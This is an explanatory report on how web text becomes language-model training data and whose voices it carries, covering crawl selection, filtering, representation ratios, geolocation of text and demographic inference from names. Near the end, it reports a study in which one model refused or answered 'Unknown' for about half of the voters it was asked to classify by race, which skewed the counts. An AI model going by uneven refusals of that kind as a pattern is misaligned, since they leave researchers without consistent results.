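# Whose Voices Make Up AI Training Text, and How They Shape the Values Models Express

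## How web text becomes training data, and what "voices" and "values" mean

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to predict text. Its developers give it a corpus, a very large collection of writing, and adjust the program until it is good at guessing each token (a word or a piece of a word) from the ones before it. This first and longest stage of training, called pretraining, produces a base model. Later stages, called post-training, teach the base model to follow instructions and to prefer some answers to others. Most of the corpus comes from the public web, and nobody asked its writers who they were.

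Researchers have tried to work out who wrote the text that models learn from, where those people live and what they think, and whether any of this shows up in what models say about politics and morals. To judge that work, it helps to know what happens to a web page between its posting and its use in training. Suppose a press officer at a London charity posts an article about women who grow coffee in the Ethiopian highlands. The article is in standard British English, and most of it sets out a trade minister's case for abolishing export quotas, although the charity wants to keep them.

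### From web page to model

A charity's web page first has to get into a crawl, an automated copy of part of the web. Most open corpora draw on the archive of Common Crawl, a small Californian nonprofit whose November 2026 release contained 2.2 billion pages. For *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, Baack (2024) interviewed the archive's director and its main crawl engineer about how the crawler chooses pages. It ranks whole sites by a measure called harmonic centrality. Each site that links directly to the charity's site adds 1 to its score, each site two links away adds a half, each site three links away adds a third, and so on. The crawler is more likely to include a site with a high score, and it collects more of that site's pages. The charity's site therefore does well if newspapers and universities link to it, while a village cooperative's site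 that nobody links to may never appear.

Some sites are missing because their owners chose to keep the crawler out. It obeys robots.txt, a file that owners can use to block crawlers, and Baack names the New York Times and Facebook among the sites that do so. The archive's staff reject the popular idea that they hold a copy of the internet, and they don't know how large the web is. Common Crawl (2026) explains that it is hard to estimate how much of even a single site the archive holds, because the crawler returns less often to pages that rarely change and nobody has a full list of the pages it has never seen.

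The best-documented case of the steps after the crawl is Olmo 3, a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI released with all of their training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives counts for nearly every stage. The team started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl releases, many of them repeat crawls of the same pages.

A program then extracts the text, stripping out the page's code and, ideally, its menus and other clutter. The choice of extraction method has a measurable effect. *DataComp-LM* (2024) compared three methods, and the better two beat Common Crawl's ready-made text by at least 2.5 points on the study's benchmark score. Extraction can also remove the author's name if it sits in a part of the layout that the program discards.

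The Olmo team next dropped pages from blocklisted spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, and pages full of symbols or repetition. A small classifier then estimated each page's language, and the team kept the English ones. Such a classifier gives a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off. *FineWeb2* (2025) reports that about 40% of all documents in Common Crawl passed with a cut-off of 0.65 for English. The charity's article passes easily, but it might not have if the press officer had left long interviews in Amharic on the page. After these filters, Olmo 3 had 38.8 billion documents left, a cut of 84.6%.

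Deduplication removed three quarters of those. The team removed exact copies, then near-copies, then long passages that recur across pages, and ended with 9.7 billion documents. When several pages were nearly identical, the team kept the most recently crawled one, which can make text harder to trace to its source. If an aggregator reprinted the charity's article with a new header, the copy in the corpus may carry the aggregator's address.

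Web pages are also filtered for quality. *Data, Data, and Data*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Held, sorts quality filters into three kinds. Some apply hand-written rules. Others use a small language model, trained on something like Wikipedia, and discard text to which it assigns too low a probability. The rest use a classifier trained on examples of "good" and ordinary text, and score new pages by which they resemble. Olmo 3 uses a classifier of this last kind. Its examples of good text were largely explanations, instructions and chatbot conversations, so a high score means roughly that a page reads like a helpful answer. A later section covers how such filters affect particular groups' writing. The order of these steps varies. The pipeline in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) removes duplicates first and applies several of its filters afterwards.

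Pages that survive still don't all carry the same weight in training. Ettinger and colleagues sorted their web text into 24 topics and 20 quality levels. Their example curve discards the bottom 40% of a topic and repeats the top 5% seven times. To balance the topics, they trained many tiny models on different mixtures, measured each on a set of benchmarks, and computed the mixture that should score best. The result heavily favoured science and software, so a Python tutorial gained weight relative to an article about coffee farmers, regardless of who wrote either. The final mix contained 5.9 trillion tokens. Web pages from Common Crawl made up 76.1% of it, academic PDFs 13.6% and computer code 6.9%. The rest was mostly mathematics, with Wikipedia at 0.04% of the total.

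After pretraining the model on this mix, the Olmo team trained it on another 100 billion tokens of selected material, more than half of it synthetic (written or rewritten by a language model). Part of this material was Reddit posts and comments that GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, had turned into multiple-choice questions. Such a question has no obvious author. The team then trained the model briefly on long documents. In post-training, which came next, the model learned by imitating sample answers, from pairs of better and worse answers, and by receiving rewards for good answers to set problems.

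### Four meanings of "whose voice"

A London author wrote the charity's page about Ethiopian women in standard British English, and the page mostly presents a minister's view. The author, the women, the language variety and the minister are all fair answers to the question of whose voice the page carries.

They also call for different methods. A researcher who looks up the website's country will count the page as British, while one who counts gendered words will find many that refer to women. A dialect classifier will label the text standard English. A tool that detects stance (whether a text supports or opposes a policy) may well classify the page as opposing quotas, even though neither the press officer nor the farmers necessarily hold that view.

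*Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* (2020) distinguishes between the gender of the person speaking, the person addressed and the person a text is about. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched twelve open corpora for African American Language, a variety that many but not all African Americans use. Some of what they found was rap lyrics, and some of the text that resembled the variety came from corporate social media accounts. Using the amount of such text to measure how much Black Americans had written would therefore mean counting corporate marketing as their writing.

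The views expressed in training text presumably affect a model's opinions most directly. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, including words that an author quotes in order to reject them, and it usually has no information about the author beyond what the text reveals. An author's gender or nationality can affect the outcome only to the extent that it correlates with differences in what people write, as it often does. But a finding that some group wrote 5% of a corpus doesn't by itself predict anything about a model's answers, so any link between the two needs separate evidence.

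### The chain of selection

Most people are missing from web text before any filter runs. According to ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, 76% of the world's population uses the internet, but the share is only 32% in low-income countries, against 93% in high-income ones. The gaps between men and women (79% and 74%) and between urban and rural people (82% and 63%) are smaller. Many people who use the internet only read, and many others write in private chats or on platforms that crawlers can't access.

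One can set the whole chain out as a product:

text from a group = people in the group × share online × text each online person publishes × share of that text crawled × share of the crawled text kept

The last factor can exceed 1 when developers repeat text they like. Because the factors multiply, modest disadvantages compound. A group at 70% of the average on each of the four steps after the head count ends up with 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%, of the average group's text per person.

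Researchers know more about the ends of this chain than the middle. ITU publishes estimates of who is online, and anyone with an open corpus can run a filter and see what it removes. How much each group publishes, and how much of that a crawler picks up, is mostly guesswork, because measuring it would take a census of the web's authors, which does not exist.

### The representation ratio

Researchers usually summarize the result as a representation ratio, which is a group's share of the corpus divided by its share of a reference population. A ratio of 1 means parity, and a ratio of 0.5 means the group's share of the corpus is half its share of the population. *UniMax* (2023) defines the ratio for languages, with the world's native speakers as the reference. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024) applies the same formula to characters in stories that models write, with the United States census as the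 reference, and notes that the right comparison depends on the purpose of the study.

Whether a country is over- or underrepresented in training text depends greatly on the comparison group. Suppose a country's residents wrote 0.6% of an English-language corpus. The country has 80 million of the world's 8 billion people (1%), 30 million of its 6 billion internet users (0.5%), and 45 million of its 1.5 billion English speakers (3%). Its residents are therefore slightly overrepresented relative to internet users, but underrepresented relative to world population and English speakers.

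| Reference population | Country's share of it | Share of corpus | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the world | 1% | 0.6% | 0.6 |
| Internet users | 0.5% | 0.6% | 1.2 |
| Speakers of English | 3% | 0.6% | 0.2 |

Depending on the comparison, the same corpus under-represents the country, slightly over-represents it, or leaves out four fifths of its proportional share, and none of these figures is wrong. Using the country's share of internet users instead of its share of world population removes the "share online" link, so the ratio no longer reflects that most of the country is offline. This change multiplies the ratio by the world's online share divided by the country's, here 75% over 37.5%, or a factor of 2. With ITU's figures for low-income countries, the factor is almost 2.4, which is enough to change a finding of under-representation to one of near parity.

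The reference for comparison should therefore depend on the complaint. Someone who thinks a technology for everybody ought to draw on everybody should compare each group's share of the text with its share of the world population. If the suspicion is about a particular filter, the reference should be the text that went into it, which isolates that step's effect. Readers misinterpret a study when they treat a ratio against one population as a finding about another.

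The ratio is also misleading when a language has very few native speakers or when many of the people who write it are not native speakers. In *UniMax*, Latin and Esperanto have ratios above 1,000 because many people write them but almost nobody grows up speaking them. English has a milder version of this problem, since much of its text comes from people who learned it as a second language.

### What counts as a value

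In this research, a model's "values" are only what its outputs favour when someone tests them. Researchers commonly use three kinds of test. In the first, they give a model questions from opinion polls, either asking each one many times or reading the probability the model gives each option, and compare the spread of answers with that of a human group. The closeness of the match is called opinion alignment. In the second, they ask for free text, such as a paragraph on rent control, and classify its stance. In the third, they set up a case in which a preference would show in behaviour. For example, they give the model two job applications that are identical except for the applicant's name and check whether it treats them alike.

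None of this requires a model to believe anything, and the tests don't settle whether one does. A multiple-choice question forces an answer that the model might never volunteer, and it doesn't show how the model would weigh that answer against other goods. It also reveals little about how the model would respond twenty messages into a conversation with a user who has made their politics plain. Different kinds of test can give conflicting results. A model could endorse equal pay in every survey and still suggest lower salary requests to women than to men, and it would be odd to call only the survey answers its values. Where a study finds that training text shifted "values", the safe reading is that it shifted the particular outputs the study measured.

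### Open and closed corpora

Nearly all audits of training text examine the same few corpora, because those are the ones outsiders can download. C4 is a filtered Common Crawl snapshot from Google. The Pile, from the research group EleutherAI, combines filtered web pages with books, papers and other chosen sources. RefinedWeb is the web corpus used to train the Falcon models, and Dolma is the corpus used to train the first version of Olmo. *The FineWeb Datasets* gives their sizes as 172 billion tokens for C4, 340 billion for the Pile, 500 billion for RefinedWeb and 3 trillion for the Common Crawl part of one version of Dolma. All are smaller than the corpus used to train Olmo 3, which is more than thirty times the size of C4.

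The companies behind the most widely used chatbots offer nothing comparable. Baack notes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI run their own crawlers, and that leading companies increasingly disclose nothing about their pretraining data, citing competition. Many developers of downloadable models also keep the corpus secret, even though they publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it run.

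Findings about C4 or Dolma may apply in part to commercial models, which probably share much of their source text with those corpora. By Baack's account, more than 80% of the tokens in the corpus for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, came from Common Crawl. Common Crawl estimates that it supplies 70–90% of the training tokens for nearly all large language models. The organisation has an obvious interest in that number, and with so many corpora secret, it is hard to see how anyone could check it.

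Shared ancestry supports some conclusions better than others. Who is online, who writes and which sites attract links are facts about the web, and a company's private crawler collects from the same web, though it may select different pages. Findings about these early stages should therefore carry over reasonably well. A finding about C4's word blocklist, or about the kind of prose one classifier favors, applies to a commercial model only if its developers did something similar, which outsiders mostly can't find out. The same is true of findings about data mixing, synthetic text and post-training, which account for much of the difference between companies' models.

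## Tracing text to its countries, languages and websites

Almost every method that researchers use to place web text would classify the press officer's page about Ethiopian coffee farmers differently. A count by language would list it as English. Its address probably ends in .org, which belongs to no country. If the charity rents space on a server in Virginia, a count by server location would place the page in the United States. Software that looks for place names would link it to Ethiopia.

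All of these methods examine the page rather than its author, which is much of their appeal. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), the audit that later ones build on, Dodge, Sap and colleagues called working out an author's identity "both infeasible and ethically questionable".

### The 2021 audit of C4

Google built C4 from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot, keeping pages that a classifier scored as at least 99% likely to be English. It published the scripts for building the corpus but not the corpus itself, and running them cost thousands of dollars. Dodge and colleagues ran them, posted the corpus for anyone to download, and examined its contents. They counted 156 billion tokens in its 365 million pages.

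In a random sample of 175,000 pages, 51.3% were hosted on servers in the United States. India hosted only 3.4% as many pages as the United States, the Philippines 0.1%, Pakistan 0.06% and Nigeria 0.03%, although all four have tens of millions of English speakers. The sample therefore had about 90,000 American pages, 3,000 Indian ones and 30 Nigerian ones.

Nigeria has several large English-language newspapers, so 30 pages can't be a fair measure of what Nigerians write. The newspapers' sites are presumably hosted abroad. Dodge and colleagues warned of this problem. They also warned that internet providers keep copies of a site in several countries and send each visitor to a nearby one, so a lookup from Seattle may find an American copy of an Indian site. As estimates of who wrote C4, the American figure is probably too high and the Nigerian one is surely too low, but server data can't show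 by how much.

Google's patent site contributed more text to C4 than any other website, ahead of Wikipedia and the New York Times. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices, such as Japan's, that require filings in a language other than English. Google translates such patents by machine, so their English wording in C4 is often not the inventor's. Some applicants file their own translations, so this share is an upper estimate of how many patents were machine-translated. Dodge and colleagues also found 33.9 million tokens from American military sites, about 0.02% of the corpus.

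Machine-written text has since spread well beyond patents. According to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), the share of Common Crawl pages with AI-written or AI-edited text was 12.7 percentage points higher for English-only pages than for bilingual ones in August 2026, up from 2.2 points in February 2023. So at least an eighth of the English-only pages contained such text in August 2026. A country label on one of those pages may be correct for the site but give little information about who wrote the text.

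The views in a text can vary with the website it comes from. Dodge and colleagues counted positive and negative words in paragraphs that mentioned "Jewish" or "Arab". Across C4, 73.2% of these words were positive for "Jewish" and 65.7% for "Arab", a gap of 7.5 points. In New York Times articles the gap was 4.5 points, and in Al Jazeera articles there was none. A question-answering model built from a model trained on C4 also favoured Jewish over Arab people when it had to pick, for example, which of two women was the bad driver. The team noted that it had not shown that the text caused the model's bias.

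The audit is best known for its findings about the pages Google removed from C4. Google discarded any page that contained even one word from a list of "bad" words, originally drawn up to keep obscenities out of a search engine's suggestions. When Dodge and colleagues rebuilt C4 without this filter, it had 30 million more pages. They sorted 100,000 of the discarded pages into 50 topics and found that only 31% fell under mainly sexual topics. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics.

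The list was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientations. The team read a sample of the removed pages and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian", and 36% of those mentioning "gay", to be inoffensive or non-sexual. So the list mostly removed what it was meant to remove, but it also removed many pages about subjects like same-sex marriage.

They then ran a dialect classifier that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets by matching the tweets' locations to census data on race. The blocklist had removed 42% of the pages labelled African American English and 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those labelled White-aligned English.

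These differences are large, but the blocklist explains little of the scarcity of such writing in C4. Only 0.07% of the finished corpus was labelled African American English. If the blocklist had not removed 42% of such writing, the share would be about 0.11%. The rest of the gap comes from who publishes web pages, from the crawler and the other filters, or from the classifier, which was trained on tweets and may not recognise the variety in longer prose.

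The team's page and token counts also imply that the blocklist tended to remove longer pages. The discarded pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining pages about 430, presumably because a longer page has more chances to contain a listed word. As a result, the blocklist removed 8% of the pages but 21% of the text.

### Counting languages

C4 is designed to be in English. For the web as a whole, Common Crawl publishes language counts with its releases. Its software estimates each page's main language and counts the pages in each language, so a one-line notice has the same weight as a long essay.

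*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of models' proficiency in 30 languages, reproduces the languages' shares of pages in the March 2026 crawl. English has 41.06%. The next largest shares among the 30 languages are German (5.98%), Japanese (5.72%), Chinese (4.99%), Spanish (4.66%) and French (4.61%). Arabic has 0.65%. Fijian and Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, have about 0.0001% each, or some 2,000 pages in a crawl of two billion.

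That list omits Russian. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) includes it, and compares each language's share of Common Crawl pages with its share of the world's speakers. Dividing one by the other gives the representation ratio.

| Language | Share of Common Crawl pages | Share of speakers | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42.1% | 18.5% | 2.3 |
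| Russian | 6.5% | 3.1% | 2.1 |
| German | 5.7% | 1.6% | 3.6 |
| Japanese | 5.6% | 1.5% | 3.7 |
| Chinese | 5.6% | 14.3% | 0.4 |
| French | 4.4% | 3.8% | 1.2 |
| Spanish | 4.4% | 6.8% | 0.6 |
| Arabic | 0.7% | 4.1% | 0.2 |

English dominates Common Crawl, but German and Japanese are better represented relative to their number of speakers. Common Crawl acknowledges that its data has always leaned towards English. It is hard to tell how much of this lean comes from the web and how much from the crawler, because there is no agreed figure for how much of the web is in English. W3Techs (2026), a company that surveys websites, puts English at 49.7% of sites. *1st MECILDI runs 4/2026* (2026), from OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, puts it at 22% of pages on the million most visited sites, using a method that accounts for sites with versions in many languages. OBDILCI has long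 campaigned against the higher figure, so its estimate should be treated with some caution, but its objection is sound, because it is misleading to count a hotel site as English when it has one English version and nineteen in other languages.

Errors in language identification barely affect the figure for English but can ruin the one for a small language. If the software mislabelled one English page in 100,000 as Fijian, the false Fijian pages would outnumber the true ones by about four to one. In practice the tools are not very accurate. *CommonLID* (2026), by Common Crawl and its partners, provides real web text in 109 languages for testing them. Common Crawl reports that the best of eight tools scored 60, on a scale where 100 means that a tool finds every text in a language and never applies the label wrongly.

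Even a perfect count of languages wouldn't show which countries the text came from. *Infini-News* (2026), a searchable collection of 1.36 billion news articles from Common Crawl, contains 88 million articles in Russian but lists only 48 million articles as coming from Russia. At least 40 million of the Russian-language articles must therefore come from sites that it assigns to another country or to none.

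Spelling and vocabulary can also help identify which variety of a language a text uses. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, compared 1,813 pairs of American and British forms across six corpora. In C4, American forms made up 75% of uses for spelling and 67% for vocabulary, and they were also more common than British forms in the other five corpora. This is good evidence about which variety is most common in training text, but weaker evidence about how much of it Americans wrote, since many people elsewhere learn American spelling at school or have software that imposes it.

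### Web addresses

Country-code endings such as .de or .ke are an incomplete guide to a website's nationality, because many sites use endings that aren't tied to a country. On Common Crawl's statistics page, European endings account for 29.7% of pages in 2026, Asian ones for 8.9%, South American ones for 3.0%, North American ones for 1.6% and African ones for 0.6%. The North American figure understates the continent's presence on the web because Americans mostly use .com. Together, .com and .net cover 45% of pages, and anyone anywhere can register one.

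Other web address endings officially belong to a country but are used mostly by people elsewhere. Dodge and colleagues list the 25 endings with the most text in C4, and .tk ranks above South Africa's .co.za. The .tk ending belongs to Tokelau, a Pacific territory of about 1,500 people whose registry for years gave foreigners addresses for free.

*FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026), the newest large audit, uses the whole web address to try to assign a country to each of the 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and FineWeb2, two open corpora drawn from Common Crawl. Its program first looks for an explicit country setting in the address. If there is none, it checks a table of 1.3 million sites and parts of sites, which the team compiled from the languages and locales that sampled pages declared. It then tries other hints in the address, and finally the country-code ending.

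The program assigned a country to 25.6% of the documents. British English was the largest group, with 1.33 billion documents. American pages mostly sit at .com addresses, which presumably gave the program little evidence of their country, so this count doesn't show that the British write more of the web than Americans do. Labelled and unlabelled pages differ systematically, so the country shares in the labelled quarter can't be applied to the rest.

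The team also checked how often different kinds of evidence agree, using 1,000 addresses at each level of confidence. Where the program was most confident, its label matched the country of the server 21.9% of the time and the locale declared in the page's code 41.4% of the time. All three matched only 9.1% of the time. Al Ghussin and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to real ambiguity. For example, a recipe page written in Arabic for Egyptians can sit on a French company's servers under a .com address. They tell users not to read the labels as authors' locations. Their figures also show that server-based audits, like the one of C4, and address-based audits agree too rarely to be used to check each other.

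Country totals can hide how few websites the text comes from. Al Ghussin and colleagues sampled text from nearly 6,000 combinations of language and region, such as Moroccan Arabic. In 34% of these, a single website supplied more than half of the documents. In 83 combinations, every document came from one website, typically a multilingual portal or a site full of machine translations. Auditors may therefore mistake one company's output for evidence of a country's culture.

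Sampling can also create false gaps. An earlier version of the analysis sampled about one in fifty English pages, and the Caribbean seemed to lack text on whole areas of culture. The gap disappeared in the full corpus.

Tracing text to a website takes less guesswork, because open corpora usually keep each page's address, which researchers can match against a list of known publishers. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) used this method to pull state media articles out of FineWeb, and a later section covers Chinese state media. A match identifies the publisher with near certainty, but not the wire reporter who wrote the story. The method also misses copies reprinted on sites that aren't on the list.

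### Place names in the text

Geoparsing is the automatic extraction of places from text. The software first finds the words that name a place, then decides which place they name. Both steps are harder than they sound. *Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for each: "Buffalo" may be a city or an animal, and "Cambridge" may be in England or Massachusetts.

They tested the available methods on captions containing about 57,000 places from around the world. Matching words against a list of place names found 80% of the places, but only 24% of its country labels were right. They then had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, pick out the place names, look up candidates in a geographical database and use the context to choose among them. This method found 91% of the places, and 97% of its country labels were right. The scores were nearly as good for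 sentences about ten poorer or smaller countries, such as Yemen and Tuvalu.

Basu and colleagues used the method on image captions, and nobody seems to have applied it with the same quality to a text corpus like Dolma. Across three collections of English captions, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the captions with a location, Africa for 3.8% and South America for 1.8%. In Spanish captions from one of the collections, South America's share was 26.4%. Some of a region's apparent neglect therefore comes from the choice to collect English captions.

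Although the technical problem is nearly solved, the method still measures which countries people write about, so a Canadian's holiday photos from Kenya count as Kenyan. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026), another audit of captions, also treats its country figures as counts of references, not of contributors' origins.

Street addresses might be better evidence of where a page comes from, since a business often prints its own. In *Quantifying Geospatial in the Common Crawl Corpus*, Ilyankou, Wang and colleagues (2024) had a language model search about 120,000 pages, reviewed its answers by hand, and estimated that 18.7% of documents contain an address or map coordinates. They did not count these by country, and an address may belong to a hotel being reviewed rather than to the site's owner. Some site owners state where they live on "about me" pages, and a later section covers a study that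 uses those statements.

### Who writes on Reddit and Wikipedia

Researchers can survey contributors to a few big platforms. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues used such surveys in their well-known argument that an enormous corpus can still represent few kinds of people. They argued that young people and rich countries are overrepresented online. Harassment and uneven moderation then drive some people off the main platforms, and word filters remove part of what the rest write. They cited a 2016 report by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, in which 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29, and surveys in which women and girls made up 8.8–15% of Wikipedia's contributors.

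Reddit mattered to the argument mostly because its users helped choose the text that models were trained on. OpenAI trained GPT-2, its 2019 model, on pages that Reddit posts linked to, so young American men had a large influence on which pages were included, even when they had written none of them. An expanded version of that collection made up 22% of the training mix for GPT-3, according to Dodge and colleagues.

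The largest survey of Wikipedia's contributors dates from late 2008, when the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, and a research institute of the United Nations University invited visitors to fill in a questionnaire. About 176,000 people responded, and 12.7% of the editors among them were women. In a 2011 survey of some 5,000 editors, about 9% were women.

Both samples consist of people who chose to answer. In *The Wikipedia Gender Gap Revisited* (2013), Hill and Shaw estimated how much this skewed the 2008 results. Pew had asked a random sample of American adults whether they read Wikipedia, and Hill and Shaw reweighted the 2008 respondents to match the readership Pew found. The estimated share of women among editors rose from 12.7% to 16.1% overall, and from 17.8% to 22.7% among American adults. The correction assumes that the people who skip a survey are similar among readers and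 editors, which may not hold. Still, an increase of about a quarter in a survey of 176,000 people suggests that a large sample does not prevent this bias.

Survey data on Reddit users comes from better samples but less useful questions. Pew surveyed 5,733 American adults in 2023, and 27% of the men and 17% of the women said they used Reddit, so men made up roughly 60% of its adult American users. Usage was 44% among adults under 30 and 3% among those 65 and over. Pew drew its sample at random, so these figures are fairly reliable for the United States, but they exclude teenagers and all other countries, and they don't distinguish occasional readers from people who post all day.

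That last gap matters most for training text because a small minority of users writes most of the text on such platforms. *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia* (Priedhorsky, Chen et al., 2007) traced words in articles back to the editors who added them and weighted each word by how often people viewed it. One in a thousand editors wrote the words that received nearly half of all views.

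Suppose 60% of a forum's 10,000 members are men, but 100 members write half of the text and 90 of those are men. If everyone else writes equal amounts, men write about 75% of the text. If 90 of those 100 were women instead, men would write about 35%. A membership survey would show 60% men in both cases. Estimating who wrote the text would require asking contributors how much they write or, better, linking their survey answers to their accounts, and the big surveys did neither.

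Bender and colleagues were probably right about the direction of the skew, and the case for it doesn't depend on any one of these percentages. But the platforms' weight in training has changed since then. Wikipedia is a negligible part of a mix like Olmo 3's, so its gender gap can't affect a model much through its share of the training text.

### Searching a whole corpus

Most of the audits above rely on samples or web addresses, because few people had the resources to search the text itself. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) made this easier with a set of tools, which it applied to ten corpora totalling 35 terabytes, including C4 and the Pile. The tools can count across every document, showing which websites supplied the most tokens or which phrases recur most, and a search index returns the documents that contain a given phrase. The paper found that about half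 of the documents in RedPajama, an open copy of the corpus behind Meta's first Llama model, were duplicates.

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) made counting phrases much faster. Its program sorts every position in a corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it, so all occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in the list. The program can then count them from the positions of the first and last, in a fraction of a second, even over trillions of tokens.

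With such an index, someone who suspects that a corpus contains a charity's wording or a ministry's slogan can search for it, count its occurrences, and read the pages where it appears to learn whether their writers endorse or mock it. The search works only on released corpora, and it misses paraphrases and translations. It also doesn't account for how often developers repeated a page in training, so a phrase with a thousand occurrences may have had less influence than one with two hundred.

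## Inferring who wrote a text from names and writing style

A researcher can't learn anything about the press officer who wrote the article on Ethiopian coffee growers from web addresses and phrase counts. If the article were signed "Leslie Smith", the researcher could try demographic inference, estimating someone's gender, race, age or origin from indirect signs such as a name, an address or a way of writing. Social scientists routinely use it on lists of voters, scientists and social media users. It is much harder to use on training text because most web pages have no author name.

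### First names and gender

The simplest tools are lookup tables. They use records that list both name and gender, such as American birth registrations, to give the share of people with each name who are women. *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition* (Lockhart, King and Munsch, 2023) gives the example of a table in which 77% of people named Leslie are women. A tool that assigns each name its most common gender labels every Leslie a woman and is wrong about 23% of them. Better statistics can't fix this error, because nothing in the name distinguishes those Leslies from the rest.

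A table can also be inaccurate when the people in it differ from the people under study. An American table is unreliable for a Londoner named Leslie, since many British women spell the name Lesley. Andrea is usually a woman's name in the United States and a man's name in Italy. Even one profession can be too varied for a single table. Women make up 56% of the American Sociological Association, but 83% of its section on sex and gender and 33% of its section on mathematical sociology. Using a table that suits the whole association would probably undercount women in the first section and overcount them in the second.

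To measure the errors, Lockhart and colleagues emailed about 140,000 authors who had published in sociology, economics and communication journals. Of these, 19,924 (14%) described their own gender, race and background in a survey. The team then ran four tools that infer gender and four that infer race on the names the authors had published under.

Genderize.io, the most popular tool for inferring gender from names, was wrong about 4.6% of the scholars. It misgendered women 3.5 times as often as men. It was wrong about 43% of Chinese women and 13% of Chinese men, and about every non-binary scholar, since it can only return "male" or "female". English-language publishing causes some of the errors with Chinese names. Two names can be recognisably masculine and feminine in Chinese characters, but a journal in English prints both as "Zhang Wei".

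Race was harder to infer. The four tools correctly guessed the race of between 47% and 86% of the scholars, even though the team counted a guess as correct if it matched any of the categories a person had chosen. The best tool misclassified fewer than 10% of White, Chinese and Korean scholars, but more than half of Black, Filipino, and Middle Eastern or North African scholars.

Because the response rate was so low, the overall error rates may not hold for all authors in these fields. The team reasonably argues that the rates for particular groups are more reliable. All of the rates make the tools look somewhat better than they are, because the team left out names that a tool could not classify.

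Group totals are more accurate than individual labels because some of the errors cancel. The survey's figures imply that genderize.io was wrong about roughly 2% of men and 6.6% of women. Among the 10,656 men and 7,540 women it labelled, it would have mislabelled about 200 men as women and 500 women as men. About 700 labels would be wrong, but the count of women would be only about 300, or 4%, too low.

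### Surnames, addresses and race

The standard American method for race is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It starts from the makeup of the population and adjusts for a person's surname and address. In the notation of McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, simplified a little, it is Bayes' rule:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race) × P(surname | race) × P(place | race)

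The United States Census supplies all three terms on the right. The method multiplies them for each racial group and scales the results to add up to 1.

Imagine an invented country has five White residents for every Black one and no other groups. A certain surname is twice as common among Black people as among White people, and Black people are four times as likely as White people to live in a certain neighbourhood. Before we know a resident's name or address, the odds that they are Black are 1 to 5. If they have the surname, the odds double to 2 to 5, a probability of 29%. If they also live in that neighbourhood, the odds rise to 8 to 5, a probability of 62%.

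Multiplying the terms in this way assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. This is roughly true of White Americans named Smith, but less true of the census category "Asian", which includes people of Indian, Chinese and Filipino descent, among others. McCartan and colleagues point out that an Asian American named Gupta is more likely than others in the category to live in the eastern United States. The method also needs census tables of surnames and neighbourhoods, so it can't be usefully applied to a press officer in London.

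Newer tools learn from the spelling of names. Some are small neural networks trained on voter files in which people state their race. General-purpose language models can infer ethnicity from names without special training, and they work outside the United States. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) reports that the best model correctly classified up to 84.7% of voters in balanced samples from Florida and North Carolina, compared with 68.2% for BISG. Language models also correctly identified the religious sect of 64.3% of Lebanese voters from their names.

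### When a model declines to answer

Such accuracy figures usually count only the names that a tool labels. *Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) tested how much this matters by running three language models and five traditional tools on the names of 19,998 voters from North Carolina's register, which records the race people report. The sample had equal numbers of White, Black and Hispanic voters and smaller groups of Asian and other voters. The table covers some of the tools and the 17,998 voters who reported one of the four main categories. WRU is an implementation of BISG, and pyethnicity is a neural network trained on voter files.

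| Tool | Voters labelled | Correct among those labelled | Correct among all voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| pyethnicity | 100.0% | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| WRU, surname and neighbourhood | 99.6% | 74.1% | 73.8% |
| WRU, surname only | 99.9% | 63.5% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.7% | 78.6% | 71.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 95.6% | 73.5% | 70.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.5% | 89.3% | 45.1% |

Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, has the best score on the voters it labelled but the worst on all voters. It refused to classify about 21% of the voters and answered "Unknown" for another 29%. Most of the names it labelled were easy to classify. On the voters that both tools labelled, pyethnicity was right 90.0% of the time and Haiku 89.3%. When the team counted only the half of pyethnicity's labels with the highest confidence, accuracy rose to 94.1%.

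Haiku gave no label to 75% of the Black voters and 67.5% of the White ones, but to only 18.2% of the Hispanic ones. Anyone who counted only the labelled voters would conclude that Black voters made up 9.7% of the sample, when they made up 25%. Who got a label also depended on the prompt, so two researchers using the same model on the same list could end up studying different people. Adding the voter's county, which should have helped, cut the share of labelled voters to 31%. In a trial on 200 names, asking for "ethnic or cultural background" instead of race cut that share to 1%.

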